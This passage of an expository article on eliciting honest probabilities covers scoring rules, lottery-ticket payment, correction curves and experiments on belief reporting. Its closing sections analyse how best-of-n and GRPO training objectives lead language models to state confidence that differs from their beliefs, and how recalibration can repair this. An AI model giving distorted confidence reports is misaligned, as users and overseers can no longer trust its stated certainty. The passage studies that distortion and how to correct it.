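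Best-of-n training for a shared event adds random noise to the log-odds of the belief, so the client needs many reports. With n = 8, a report above 0.95 is almost as common at a belief of 0.5 as at a belief of 0.9, so seeing one barely helps him tell the two beliefs apart. The median report equals the belief, however, and he can ask a model the same question repeatedly. With m independent reports, the log-odds of the sample median have a standard error of about

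$$\frac{2(n-1)}{\sqrt m}.$$

Reducing the error to 0.2, which is 5 percentage points for probabilities near one half, takes about 100 reports at n = 2 and 4,900 at n = 8.

How to summarize several reports depends on the objective. For the exponential objective that Jiang and colleagues used, with the logarithmic score and β above 1, the client should take the average report instead of the median. If a model states its pass@n rate as its confidence in each separate answer, one report is enough. If the attempts are independent, a stated confidence of 0.76 at n = 4 means that each answer has a 30% chance of being right (1 − 0.24^(1/4)).

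### Paying the inverse utility

The client can also change the payment so that the forecaster has no reason to misreport. If he knows her utility function u, he can pay her u⁻¹(s), the amount of money whose utility equals her score s. Her expected utility then equals her expected score, which she maximizes by reporting honestly. Bickel credits this result to Winkler (1969), and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note that Savage (1971) called it "paying in utiles".

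Suppose a forecaster with square-root utility is paid the square of her quadratic score, in dollars. If she honestly reports a 0.9 chance of rain, she earns 98 cents if it rains and 3.6 cents if it stays dry, instead of the 99 and 19 cents she would earn from the unsquared score. Squaring widens the gap between the two payments by just enough to offset her dislike of the gamble.

If she is actually risk-neutral, the same payment makes her report like someone with squared utility, who claims certainty for any belief of two thirds or more. The client cannot later work out which of those beliefs she held. If he had instead used the ordinary quadratic rule and corrected her report afterwards, he could redo the correction when he got a better estimate of her utility.

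Obtaining that estimate is the main difficulty. Holt's *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions and Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (1979) shows that swapping the roles of probability and utility in a general scoring procedure for beliefs can lead a risk-averse person to reveal her utility function. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that measurements of risk aversion are always noisy and that a person's current emotions can affect them. Even with that estimate, probability weighting would still distort her reports, as Carvalho found.

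### Paying in lottery tickets

A client who doesn't know the utility function can fix a prize and let the score determine the chance of winning it. If her chance of winning is P, the forecaster's expected utility is

$$P\,u(\text{prize})+(1-P)\,u(0).$$

This is linear in P whatever the shape of u, so she wants the highest chance of winning, which she gets by reporting honestly. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace the idea to Smith (1961), who imagined hiding a diamond in a large pile of beeswax, so that shares of the wax serve as chances of getting the diamond. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the principle to the Brier score and to a method for eliciting opinions when no outcome data exist.

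*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives a simple way to run the lottery. For a yes/no event, the client draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the number exceeds the squared error of the report. A forecaster who reports a 0.9 chance of rain wins with probability 0.99 if it rains and 0.19 if it doesn't.

Lottery payment can remove the flat zone under CVaR. If the forecaster's chance L of losing is below α, her CVaR is the prize times 1 − L/α, and otherwise it is zero. With the quadratic score, honestly reporting a belief p makes L equal to p(1−p), which is at most one quarter. She therefore reports honestly at every belief if α is above one quarter. At α = 0.1, she does so only for beliefs below 0.11 or above 0.89. Between those values, her CVaR is zero whatever she reports, so she has no reason to prefer any particular report.

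The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so the client cannot convert it into a chance of winning unless he restricts the reports. If he allows reports from 0.01 to 0.99, he can set the chance of winning to 1 + (ln q)/(ln 100), where q is the reported probability of the actual outcome.

### Do lottery tickets work in practice?

Early results were mixed. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found evidence that paying in lottery tickets makes people behave as if their utility were linear when they report beliefs under the quadratic score. Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probability under their method. But a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink suggested that paying in lottery tickets does not make people risk-neutral.

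Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether knowing the incentives makes people more honest. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability, from 0.2 to 0.8, that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked for that probability. Each student did this ten times, for a chance at an $8 prize under Hossain and Okui's rule. All the students read that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning.

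The treatments had about 60 students each and differed in what else the students saw. One group saw the chance of winning under each color for any report they considered. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no numbers about the incentives. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated probability.

| | Both chances shown | Chances and calculator | No numbers |
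|---|---|---|---|
| False reports when the probability was 0.5 | 24.6% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports at other probabilities | 52.8% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Of all reports at other probabilities: moved toward 0.5 | 28.3% | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| Moved toward the nearer extreme | 17.2% | 16.4% | 10.8% |

Utility curvature cannot explain this pattern, since it has no effect on a choice between chances of one prize. The students' separately measured risk attitudes did not predict their false reports. A student who believes the probability of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Her overall chance falls by only one percentage point. She may fail to combine the two chances, or she may want to even them out as a risk-averse person would even out money. The calculator removed some of the movement toward one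 half, so the students probably reported falsely in part because they had difficulty combining the chances.

In another treatment, students learned about the incentives gradually, from feedback after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, which supports the claim that information about incentives increases misreporting. But at probabilities other than 0.5, 27.5% of reports in the last two rounds moved toward the nearer extreme and only 8.7% toward the center. The treatment therefore doesn't support the claim that this information biases reports toward the center, although Danz and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

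*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the center bias, but it reanalyzes the original data, so it does not show whether other people would behave the same way. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that methods designed to reward honesty do not always produce better data than asking people without paying them for accuracy. Lottery payment may still improve on paying the quadratic score in money. The client can also leave out the table of chances and tell forecasters only that honesty is best, but then they have to trust him.

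### Measuring a correction curve

The client can also measure the distortion and correct for it without assuming a utility function. He first pays the forecaster for reports on events with known probabilities and plots her reports against those probabilities. When she later reports on an event whose probability is unknown, he uses the curve to find the known probability for which she gave the same report. If she reported 70% for a known chance of 80%, he interprets a later 70% as 80%. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) developed this method in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, and it corrects for both probability weighting and curved utility.

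When Offerman and colleagues measured the reporting curves of 93 people, 15.3% of the reports were exactly one half, compared with 5% expected under honest reporting. Different beliefs can lead to a report of one half, so the curve cannot be used to recover the belief behind it. They also applied the correction to beliefs about stock prices. They could not observe the true beliefs, so they checked whether the probabilities added up, which shaded reports usually don't. For example, a forecaster with ab = 1 under the logarithmic score who believes 0.2 and 0.3 for two mutually exclusive events reports 0.333 and 0.396, which sum to 0.729, but she reports 0.5 for "either". The correction reduced such violations in the experiment but did not eliminate them.

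In an earlier version of the method, the correction made little difference. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) showed 21 people series of coin tosses and asked for the probability that each came from a coin that tended to repeat its last result. They also had each person choose among the same payments at nine sets of known odds. They excluded three people whose curves fell at some point, because a falling curve has no usable inverse. For the others, the correction changed 79% of reports by 5 percentage points or less and moved the average report from 60.8% to 60.3%. The correct average was 45.9%, so most of the error was in people's beliefs.

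The small payments may explain why there was so little to correct. A person could earn at most about 56 cents from one report, compared with $9 in the control group in Burkina Faso, where Armantier and Treich found clear shading. A curve measured at one stake may therefore not correct reports accurately at another.

The correction may also fail when applied to a different kind of event from the one used to measure it. In that control group, a curve measured on simple ranges of numbers would raise the slope of reports about the sum of two dice only from 0.49 to about 0.66, whereas honest reports of the true probabilities would have a slope of 1. But some of the remaining flatness may reflect students' mistaken beliefs about the dice, which the correction should not remove.

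### Estimating the average belief of a group

A client who surveys many forecasters may know the distribution of their risk attitudes but not each person's attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose that the client compute the belief each report implies under each possible risk coefficient, average those beliefs using the known distribution, and then average over forecasters. In 50 simulated surveys of 20 forecasters each, the estimates had a mean of 0.711 and a standard deviation of 0.031, and the true mean belief was 0.714. In a second simulation, in which the client overestimated risk aversion, the estimates averaged 0.253 and the true mean was 0.273.

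The estimate does not in general approach the true mean as the number of forecasters grows, although they also claim that it does. Suppose everyone believes 0.9, and half the forecasters have ab = 0 and half have ab = 1 under the logarithmic score. The first half report 0.9 and the second half report 0.75. The procedure converts 0.9 to the average of 0.9 and 0.988, and 0.75 to the average of 0.75 and 0.9. The overall estimate is 0.884, however many people take part. They overlook in their proof that a report is evidence about the forecaster's risk attitude, since only risk-neutral people report 0.9 in this population.

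The estimate is still much better than the plain average of the reports, 0.825. With the logarithmic score and exponential utility, if risk attitudes are independent of beliefs, the client can recover the average log-odds of the beliefs exactly in a large group by dividing the average log-odds of the reports by the average of 1/(1+ab). In the example, this gives 1.648/0.75 = 2.197, the log-odds of 0.9.

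### Repairing a trained model

The most direct repair for a trained model is to maximize the average proper score, without dividing by the spread of scores within a group. A trainer who wants best-of-n for another purpose, such as finding varied solutions, can apply it to correctness alone and average the quadratic term over attempts. The reported confidence then doesn't affect the best-of-n term, so honest confidence is optimal.

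Transforming the reward is less reliable because the transformation has to match how the objective combines rewards. Suppose a trainer tries to cancel the exponential in the objective that Jiang and colleagues used by setting the reward to (1/β) ln s, where s is the quadratic score. The exponential of β times this reward is s, as intended. But the objective takes a logarithm for each question before averaging over questions, so training maximizes the average logarithm of the score. A model with a belief of 0.9 should then report 0.784, as a person with logarithmic utility would.

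Lottery rewards can also backfire. Suppose each of n attempts at a shared event wins a reward of 1 with probability equal to its quadratic score, and the draws are independent. Under best-of-n, the model should give the same report every time, with

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(2n-1)} .$$

At n = 4, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.578. The client can still recover the belief from that one report by raising the reported odds to the seventh power.

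Recalibration corrects a model's reports without changing the model. The client collects reports on resolved questions that he did not use in training, and replaces each new report with the frequency of "yes" among those resolved questions with similar reports. He doesn't need to know the objective. If the model tempers its beliefs as an exponential-utility forecaster does under the logarithmic score, he only has to estimate one number, the factor 1 + ab by which to multiply the log-odds. Estimating each frequency separately takes more data. Measuring a frequency near 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 225 independent questions.

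Recalibration cannot restore distinctions that the reports have lost. In the simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, standard GRPO left the model with only two reports, 0.99 and 0.01. If the true rates are evenly spread, recalibration changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, which are perfectly calibrated but still only two values. This raises the average quadratic score from 0.755 to 0.813, compared with 0.833 for honest reports.

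The correction then depends on the mix of questions. If the client later asks mostly about events with rates near 0.6, the corrected report of 0.75 will be too high. A one-to-one distortion doesn't have this problem, because each report corresponds to the same true rate whatever the mix.

Recalibration estimates how often events happen when a forecaster gives a particular report, which may differ from the probability she believes. If she is overconfident but reports probabilities less extreme than her beliefs, the two errors can cancel, and a curve fitted to outcomes would then leave her reports unchanged. Those reports suit a client who wants accurate forecasts, but a researcher who wants to recover her beliefs still needs a curve measured on events whose probabilities the forecaster knows.
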